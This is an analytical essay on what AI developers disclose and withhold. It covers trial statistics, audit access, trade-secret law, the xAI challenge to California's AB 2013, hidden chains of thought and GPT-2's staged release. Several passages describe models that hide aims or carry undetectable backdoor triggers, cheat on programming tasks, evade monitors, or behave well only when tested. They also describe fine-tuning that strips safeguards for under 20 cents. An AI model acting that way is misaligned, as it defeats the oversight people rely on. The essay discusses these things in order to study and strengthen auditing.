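| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

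After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be about 3%. Even after 3,000 trials without a failure, a product used a million times a day might still fail 1,000 times a day.

The number of trials needed depends on the claim. Twenty trials without a failure on OpenAI's very hard or impossible tasks would have been enough to show that Astra stays within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model with Sol's failure rate of 48% would achieve that only about once in 500,000 attempts. But the same result would be compatible with a failure rate of 14% for Astra, so it would be poor evidence that Astra can work unsupervised on a company's servers.

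The calculation also favors developers because it treats the trials as independent and similar to real use. If a tester runs 30 prompts 100 times each, the 3,000 trials provide a lot of evidence about those 30 prompts but little about how the model will respond to other prompts from users. The report therefore needs to describe the variety of the trials as well as their number.

### A claim about hidden aims

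Suppose a developer states that its model does not secretly pursue aims of its own. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for this, because a model with such an aim might hide it when it seemed to be observed, or act on it only after a particular trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word triggers, far more than anyone could try.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, describes an experiment on what investigators need to find a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim.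 The fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

This is good evidence that access matters, although four teams are a small sample. The researchers had also planted the aim partly through documents in the training data, which the teams could search. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such traces.

Even complete access to a model's weights may not reveal a trigger that its developer has hidden. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the trainer of certain simple models can hide a trigger that nobody can feasibly detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not cover large language models. Still, an outsider who suspects the developer of planting a trigger may have to observe the training, including how the random starting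 numbers are chosen.

No developer can currently disclose enough for an outsider to check the broad claim that a model is free of deception. A developer could instead make a narrower claim. For example, it could say that its researchers used a particular method to search a named version's activations (the numbers a network computes as it works on an answer) and found no sign of deception, and that they used the same method to find 18 of 20 aims that colleagues had planted in test models. An outsider with access to the models could test this claim and show if it was false.

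### Access, from queries to staff

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and others, argues that auditors need a model's weights and internal workings, as well as the documents, code, data and internal test results that explain how the developer made it. Most outside auditors at the time could only send a model queries and read its answers.

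| Access | A claim that it makes checkable | What an outsider still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The model usually refuses a certain kind of request | That failures are extremely rare |
| Token probabilities | A particular bad answer to a particular prompt is very unlikely | That no other prompt works |
| Fine-tuning (training the model further) | The model lacks an ability and is not merely declining to use it | How the ability got there, if it appears |
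| Weights and activations | The model resists attacks designed with knowledge of its internals | What the developer did during training |
| Checkpoints | An ability appeared, or a safeguard took effect, at a certain stage | Which documents caused the change |
| Training data and code | The data contains no benchmark questions, or the filters worked as described | What staff knew and decided |
| Staff and internal records | The company ran the tests it describes and left none out | That nobody is lying or hiding records |

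Token probabilities help testers measure failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a tester can calculate, for example, that a model would give a certain dangerous reply once in ten million attempts. Ruling out that rate by sampling would take about 30 million trials. But the tester has to think of the dangerous reply first, and the calculation becomes much harder if the model writes a long chain of thought before answering.

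Fine-tuning is a quick way to test how easily a model's safeguards can be removed. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. People who had only queried the model could have seen it refuse thousands of requests without suspecting that this was possible.

An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't have to guess which prompts will get a forbidden answer. A program can calculate which change to a prompt would most raise the probability of that answer, make the change, and repeat. If such an attack fails, that is better evidence that the model is robust than any number of failed guesses, though a cleverer attack might still succeed.

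Many of the most important claims are about what the company did, so outsiders cannot check them by examining the model. For example, OpenAI says it paused internal work that did not comply with its new rules for Astra. Even with all the model's weights and training data, an outsider could not tell whether this happened. They would need the computing cluster's logs and interviews with the people who stopped the work.

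*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance, and recommends the lowest as a baseline for leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the lower levels, auditors must still trust much of the information the company gives them, while the highest level is meant to withstand a company that is trying to deceive them. A statement that "independent auditors" have checked a company therefore means little unless the company also says what the auditors could see.

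Levels of access don't have to come in a fixed order. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's weights, but outsiders can't search its training data. At another company, an outside assessor might interview staff without receiving the weights. It makes more sense to start with the claim and ask for whatever could show it to be false.

### When more pages mean less scrutiny

Critics of disclosure object that a developer can bury a problem by publishing too much, and OpenAI's mathematics release gives them a good example. Many of its 722 manuscripts are over 100 pages long. If an expert needed two weeks for each, checking them all would take about 28 years. Even OpenAI's guide to the collection is around 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the summaries overwhelming to go through, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios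 matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the 30 had a formal proof.

Poor writing made things worse. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship.

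A reader of a 217-page safety report may give up before finding the one table that matters, and the company can then say it disclosed the problem. But a shorter report would not help if it left out the number of trials or the prompts, which take up little space. Much of the length of system cards comes from results that have no bearing on whether the model is safe to release.

A developer could solve most of this by listing its main claims at the front, each with its evidence and a note on how far anyone has verified it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, similarly said of the October papers that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

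Long documents are also less of an obstacle now that outsiders can use AI to search them. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper, and in 3 minutes and 24 seconds it found that the paper used four derivatives while the Lean code used five. They could do this only because OpenAI had published both the paper and the code, and they had to know enough mathematics to suspect that lemma.

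## Trade secrets and competition as reasons to withhold

An outsider who wants to check how a developer trained a model needs the model's data, code and checkpoints, which are also what the developer least wants competitors to have. Companies often refuse to share this material, calling it a trade secret, but only some of what they withhold clearly meets the legal definition.

### What makes something a trade secret

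Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets nearly the same test. A combination can be secret even when every part of it is public, so a developer could claim the particular mixture of well-known websites in its training data as a trade secret.

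A patent lasts about 20 years, and its owner has to publish how the invention works. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but the law protects it only against people who obtain or use it improperly, for example by stealing files or breaking a promise to keep it secret. A competitor who independently discovers a developer's secret training method may use it.

Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about a pesticide maker's test data, the US Supreme Court held that owners lose their property right if they reveal a secret to people with no duty to keep it. A confidentiality agreement creates that duty, so a developer can show its training data to an auditor and still have a trade secret afterwards. The main risk is a leak, because a court can award damages but can't undo the disclosure once the rest of the industry has the information.

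xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by Elon Musk's AI company, gives an idea of what reasonable measures look like. All xAI employees sign confidentiality provisions. The company limits access to its datasets by role and for a limited time, and it simulates security breaches.

The kinds of information that developers withhold fare differently under the test.

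| Information | Value to a competitor | Can competitors find it out anyway? | Likely claim to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Hints at the model's cost and design | Often roughly, from leaks, prices and speed | Modest, and short-lived |
| Data mixture | Shows which sources are worth acquiring | Hardly | Strong for exact sources and shares, weak for a general description |
| Training recipe | Saves expensive experiments | In part | Strong |
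| Evaluation results | Show what an unreleased model can do | Yes, for a public product, by running the test | Weak for public products, stronger for internal models |
| Incident logs | Little, apart from details of the company's systems | Sometimes, if there was an outside victim | Weak for the fact of an incident, stronger for technical details |

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Hattingh (2026) explains that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information, such as a specific recipe, which competitors can copy directly, than for general descriptions.

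The same reasoning weakens the claim that bad safety results are trade secrets. A developer may lose customers if it reveals that its model failed a test, but the law doesn't protect information just because it is embarrassing, and a competitor can't build anything with the result. The claim is stronger for records of failed training experiments, because American courts have accepted that knowing what doesn't work can be a trade secret.

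### The commercial argument

Even when the law would not protect a piece of information, a company may have a good commercial reason to withhold it. The argument has four premises:

1. The information is valuable to rivals.
2. They do not already have it.
3. Disclosure would let them use it.
4. Losing the advantage would make developers invest less.

xAI makes a plausible case that data sources are valuable. A developer that has assembled an unusual collection of legal briefs may have the best legal model until its competitors learn what to look for. xAI says they would move immediately to acquire any sources they were missing. It is harder to believe the company's similar claim about the size of its datasets. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both published how many tokens they trained on, and a competitor that knows the number still has to find the text.

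It is less clear whether rivals lack the information. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and coding. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Rivals might have caught up even faster without secrecy, so we can't conclude from these figures that it was useless. But they suggest that its benefits last for months, and a company that wants to protect a lead of a few months could publish the details after a year. Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to keep hiding the size of a model from 2023. OpenAI evidently saw little danger in revealing some old secrets when it released its log-perplexity figures.

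Staff also carry knowledge between companies. California law voids most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and join a competitor within days. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In 2025, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT. People who leave aren't allowed to take documents with them, and xAI sued a former engineer over trade secrets in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But they still know which approaches worked. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court ruled that a manager couldn't be barred from working for a competitor merely because he would inevitably use what he knew.

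Rivals can learn what OpenAI keeps secret by hiring its engineers, but academics and journalists can't. Secrecy meant to keep information from rivals therefore keeps it more reliably from the public.

Disclosing a training recipe clearly lets rivals use it. DeepSeek described its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in 2024, and after it released R1, GRPO became one of the standard ways to train reasoning models. Disclosing the amount of training compute helps rivals much less, because they still need the chips to match it.

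The claim about investment has the least evidence. Developers have kept spending more on training even though competitors often catch up within months, and companies that give their weights away have continued to build new models. But nobody has observed what would happen if all developers had to publish their recipes. They might spend less on research, or put the money into things that are harder to copy, such as data centres. The argument is strongest for the recipe and exact data mixture of a current model, and weak for incident reports.

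### What outsiders could work out

Competitors can also learn secrets by studying a product. Before a language model picks a token, it multiplies an internal list of numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wx

Here x is the internal list of d numbers, W is the matrix and z is the list of scores. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways. Someone who collects more than d lists of scores can calculate d, much as measuring enough colours from a printer could show how many inks it mixes.

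Companies' interfaces returned the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, not complete lists of scores, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could reconstruct the whole list by pushing each token to the top in turn. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method to recover, up to symmetries, the final matrix of OpenAI's small ada and babbage models for under $20. They confirmed that the hidden dimension, d, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the exact value of d for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

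The attack did not recover the other layers, so it did not produce a working copy of the model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions other attacks that work out how a model chooses among likely tokens.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it returned, and later launched o1 without token probabilities. Withholding these probabilities also deprives safety testers of a way to measure very rare failures.

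Leaks can reveal more about a model than mathematical analysis can. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, that the model had about 1.8 trillion weights. OpenAI did not confirm the number, so outside researchers could not rely on it, though it was still a useful estimate for competitors.

### Hidden chains of thought

Most of these secrets concern how a company made its model. With o1, OpenAI also began to hide much of what the model wrote, showing users only a model-generated summary of its chain of thought.

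OpenAI said in its announcement that it had decided to hide the chain of thought after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to keep its reasoning polite or within company policy, or to show users the unpolished result. It conceded that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

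The competitive reason concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions, records the answers, and discards the bad ones, for example by checking the mathematics. It then trains the student to predict the text of the remaining answers, as in pretraining.

Training a student model on another model's outputs works much better when they include a chain of thought, because the student learns little about how to solve a problem from a bare answer such as "42". DeepSeek demonstrated this by training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples generated with R1's help. The model then scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a base model of the same size directly with reinforcement learning, it scored 47%.

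Far fewer examples can be enough if the student model is already capable. In early 2025, researchers created a model called s1 by training another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini, whose reasoning was visible at the time. s1 did better than the preview of o1 on some competition mathematics.

Several American developers have accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee. The same month, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts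 that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning.

Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek had used to train its small models. But the results with s1 show that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. Anthropic also said that some of DeepSeek's prompts had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. If so, hiding the original chain of thought makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. Outsiders can't check the accusations, because the account records that support them are confidential too.

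Trade-secret law does little to protect a chain of thought that every customer can read. Companies instead rely on terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and on closing suspicious accounts. The weak trade-secret protection gives them another reason to hide the chain of thought.

After DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full reasoning, OpenAI made its summaries of o3-mini's reasoning more detailed. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had told users on Reddit that showing all of the reasoning would lead to "competitive distillation". Google and Anthropic had been showing more of their models' reasoning but switched to summaries in May 2025. Anthropic offered full access to customers who contacted its sales team. Users of the main commercial products now generally see only a summary.

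Withholding a model's full reasoning deprives outside researchers of evidence. In OpenAI experiments published in March 2025, a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its attempts to cheat on programming tasks, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. Outsiders who see only a summary of the reasoning can't tell whether it omits signs of misconduct. They also can't repeat OpenAI's tests of how well Astra evades such monitors. Customers have a smaller complaint, which is that OpenAI charges them for reasoning tokens they can't read.

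The risk of distillation justifies withholding the full text from the general public, but not from researchers who agree not to share it or train on it. A cap on the number of transcripts would give much less protection, because a thousand were enough to train s1.

### California's AB 2013 in court

California's AB 2013, the law that has put the trade-secret argument before judges, requires developers to disclose much less than a chain of thought. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law covers releases since January 2022, and Hattingh notes that it has no exception for trade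 secrets.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It posted a short summary of its data the next day and asked the court in January to block enforcement against it while the case continued. xAI made three constitutional claims:

- The state would be taking its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
- The state would be forcing it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
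- The law is too vague, because it doesn't define "dataset" and a company can't know whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

It added that consumers care about how well a model performs and that only competitors would find the information useful.

On the first claim, Hattingh doubts that a summary would reveal any secrets. If xAI has invented a better way to filter data, it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method. xAI could also argue that the law upsets expectations it relied on when it invested, which Hattingh considers the more orthodox version of the claim. *Monsanto* supports this argument less than xAI's filing suggests. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto could have a claim over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted after Congress changed the rules. By the same logic, xAI has a stronger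 claim over Grok-1, which it released in 2023, than over any model it trained after California passed AB 2013.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive, PPC Land reports. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company can't easily describe a secret in a public lawsuit, but courts often let parties file the details under seal.

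The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that the law was closely fitted to a compelling interest. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied a test that is easier for the state to meet. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but xAI needed to show that it was likely to win. He was also not persuaded that the law was too vague, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

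xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until the appeal is over, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

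OpenAI's summary suggests that xAI exaggerates the danger to trade secrets. It groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. Competitors and most other readers would struggle to learn anything from it. If California accepts such summaries, the law will put few trade secrets at risk, but it will also give the public little information. If the state requires more detail, xAI's objections will deserve more weight.

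### The suspicion about copyright

AB 2013 also requires developers to state whether their data includes copyrighted works, and critics suspect that some companies invoke trade secrets to avoid being sued over those works. Meta's disclosures fit this suspicion. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its data sources. Authors sued the company that July. When Meta released Llama 2 the same month, it described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available material. The company had good reason to expect legal trouble by then, although the lawsuit can't explain the choice of data, because Meta must have trained Llama 2 before it was filed.

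Lawsuits have since revealed sources that companies had not publicized. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Even court-ordered disclosure may be incomplete. Meta, in a copyright case against it, identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and a judge said the idea that it had used no others "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

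Developers reply that training on copyrighted works is lawful fair use in the United States and that their data would be worth hiding from competitors anyway. Both points have some support. Judges ruled in favour of Anthropic and Meta on fair use in June 2025, although the Anthropic ruling did not excuse the company's library of pirated books, and the Meta ruling rested partly on the plaintiffs' weak evidence. A company can want both to avoid lawsuits and to protect its data from competitors, which makes it hard to prove that either motive explains its silence.

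Courts can already protect a trade secret without shielding the company from liability. xAI itself cites a protective order in a case that authors brought against OpenAI, which let the authors' lawyers inspect training data but not publish it. Such an order helps only people who already know enough to sue. An illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on one of her drawings can't find out from a list of broad categories, and Popular AI points out that AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

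A developer could let copyright owners search its training data for their own works without publishing the whole mixture. It would have to verify their identities and limit the number of searches to keep competitors from using the service to work out its sources.

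## Safety as a reason to withhold

Developers withhold information to protect other people, as well as to protect their own trade secrets. Safety can be a reason to withhold information even if it has no value to a competitor.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or help someone cause harm, spreads or might spread. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, or in an idea alone, because people who learn that something is possible may try it. Drawing attention to a dangerous fact can also be a hazard, even if the fact is already public. A developer can redact the data in a report, but publishing the conclusion still reveals the idea.

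By this definition, a lot of ordinary research carries some hazard, so a developer has to ask whether publishing would help people who want to cause harm more than it would help people trying to stop them.

### When publishing helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines how much publishing helps attackers. They gain little if they would have found the information themselves or heard it from each other, if they can't understand it, or if they would still need a lot of money and skill to use it. The attackers who gain most can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Who they are depends on what the developer publishes. A new insight mostly helps very skilled attackers, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

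Publication helps defenders if it tells them about a problem they didn't already know about and gets more people to work on it. But they also need a solution that works and a cheap way to get it to everyone at risk.

| What someone publishes | What defenders can do | Who probably gains more |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet | Defenders, if the software's maker hears first |
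| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the locks, building by building | Attackers |
| A method for making a virus that is hard to vaccinate against | Very little | Attackers |
| A program that imitates voices | Stop trusting voices on the telephone | Unclear; the defence is costly |

In the debate about publishing AI research, people on both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security, where disclosure often works well. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is different because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their models to evade it, and scanning every phone call would require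 mass surveillance.

They tentatively conclude that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their calculation leaves out accidents and all the other benefits of open science, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for setting norms, but it is less useful to a company whose competitors have already released something equivalent, because withholding its own work no longer protects anyone.

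### The staged release of GPT-2

The debate that Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications*. The paper presented GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many would do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

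In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects between releases. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of text from three of the model's four sizes.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the released model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (OpenAI first said 117 million) | – |
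| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI became more willing to release the largest version of GPT-2 because readers found its output only slightly more credible than that of the next largest. An earlier Cornell experiment had been more worrying. In one group, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. However, a person had picked out the better samples, so the result reflected human selection as well as the model's ability.

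Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose 1% of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. This is why OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

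*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report by OpenAI and its partners, presents the time between stages of GPT-2's release as a chance to weigh risks against benefits. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months of staged release. It saw people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but found nobody who had written code or instructions for either. This doesn't establish whether the caution prevented misuse or was unnecessary.

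### What the critics got right

Many academics thought OpenAI was looking for publicity when it withheld GPT-2. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, took the decision more seriously in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He estimated that reproducing the model would take 80 rented graphics chips a month and cost about $50,000, and he doubled the cost to allow for mistakes. A government could easily pay that to influence an election, while a small organisation that wanted to study or counter the model could not. But Howard saw value in a couple of months' warning, and he couldn't decide whether OpenAI should have released the model.

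Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, made a similar complaint to VentureBeat. She said that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources but did little to stop malicious groups.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. He argued that knowing about nuclear weapons won't save anyone from fallout, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph. He therefore wanted as many people as possible to see what GPT-2 could do. If OpenAI thought a delay was necessary, he wrote, it should commit to a release date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, answered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.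 Shevlane and Dafoe add that people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing true reports.

The critics were right about replication. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. That month, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-weight version in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen, master's students at Brown University, wanted to show that the work didn't require an elite laboratory. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. In January 2026, Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's original training run had cost about $43,000 and that Karpathy could now beat the result for about $73.

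OpenAI's secrecy about the full-size model delayed its release by about six months. The delay seems reasonable as a warning, even though the danger turned out to be smaller than feared. Researchers had the smaller models in the meantime and eventually got the largest one too.

### Telling a safety reason from a pretext

GPT-2 is a useful standard because OpenAI said which harms it feared and how the withheld model might contribute to them. A reader can ask the same of any developer that cites safety, in three steps:

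1. What harmful act does the developer want to prevent?
2. Would the withheld item make that act easier for someone who couldn't otherwise do it?
3. Could the developer remove a smaller part and publish the rest?

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 does a poor job of justifying its secrecy on safety grounds. It cites competition and safety in a single sentence that covers everything it withheld. A fraudster who pays to use GPT-4 gains nothing from knowing how many weights it has or which chips OpenAI trained it on. Those facts might help another company build a similar model sooner, but if that was the concern, OpenAI should have said so and explained why it would be dangerous.

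It is also suspicious if a company publishes an impressive result and withholds an embarrassing one of the same kind. If it is safe to publish a model's high score on a hacking test, it is probably also safe to publish how often the model hacks without permission.

### Weights

If a model could help people commit serious crimes, its developer has a safety reason to withhold the weights. The developer can close the account of a customer who abuses its service, but it can't recall downloaded weights or stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards away. If the developer is unsure, it can withhold the weights now and release them later.

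However, withholding a model for safety prevents very little harm once anyone can download an equally capable one. Withholding also depends on good security. Stability AI had planned to let people use Stable Diffusion on its servers before releasing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

None of this justifies withholding a description of the training data or the results of safety tests. A developer can also publish a smaller model or let researchers study the large one on the developer's servers.

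### Biological results

Some of what developers learn in their tests would plainly help someone make a biological weapon, including the model's best answers, the prompts that produced them, and a precise account of which steps the model helped with most. Defenders can do little with instructions for making a weapon they have no vaccine against.

Most readers need only what any good test report contains, such as the human baseline, the number of attempts and the threshold. No one can learn how to make anything from these numbers. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, for instance, gave scores for the model's research plans without printing the plans.

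Publishing a frightening score could still attract someone who would not otherwise have thought of using the model. But if the model is public, that person can try it anyway, and withholding the score doesn't make the model less capable. Publishing the score can at least warn biosecurity experts.

### Software flaws that nobody has fixed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs that exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. The software's maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them.

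Anthropic kept its redactions fairly narrow. Carlini and colleagues described several fixed flaws in full, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For the others, they usually gave the type of software and the severity of the flaw but didn't name the software. Publishing the withheld details would have given attackers working targets, which is about as good a safety reason as a developer can have for withholding them.

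The case also weakens the older disclosure rules' assumption that maintainers can fix flaws about as fast as people find them. Anthropic had professional reviewers check the most serious reports before sending them out, partly to avoid flooding the maintainers, so thousands of flaws were waiting in a queue. Even after a fix is released, attackers can study it to find the original flaw and then break into computers whose owners haven't installed it. Given a list of known flaws, Mythos Preview wrote one such attack in under a day for less than $2,000. For the examples in that part of its post, Anthropic therefore chose flaws that maintainers had fixed more than a year earlier.

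Secrecy made some of the claims difficult for readers to verify, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged. They reported that human reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model for 89% of 198 flaws, but Anthropic had hired those reviewers.

### Test questions

Test questions are rarely dangerous in themselves, but publishing them does harm because the questions and answers end up in training data. A model that has memorised an answer looks more capable than it is. For example, if a model can solve 60% of a benchmark without memorised answers, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions, it will score 68% instead of 60% (all of the memorised fifth, plus 60% of the rest).

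Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem with software flaws. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to published instructions. They turned to unknown flaws partly because the model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. But each flaw works as a test only once, because its description may enter the next model's training data.

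Publishing a safety test also creates a risk that a model will recognise it and behave well only during that test. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that details about safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them.

The risk that models will be trained on a test justifies hiding its live questions, but not the scoring method, a few sample questions, or the number of attempts. The tester can publish old questions after replacing them. The tester must also keep the live questions secret from the developer. If a company can train on a test that the public can't read, outsiders see an inflated score and can't find out why.

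### Figures that could speed up rivals

Some people worry that a developer could start a race by revealing how capable its models are. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a company that discloses it has shifted a large amount of computing power to its internal models. Competitors might then feel compelled to automate their research faster too.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 could plausibly have encouraged other developers to build similar models. Howard observed that showing a problem can be solved at all is often the hard part of developing a technology, and by August 2019 Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion weights. Nobody knows whether Nvidia would have done so without the announcement.

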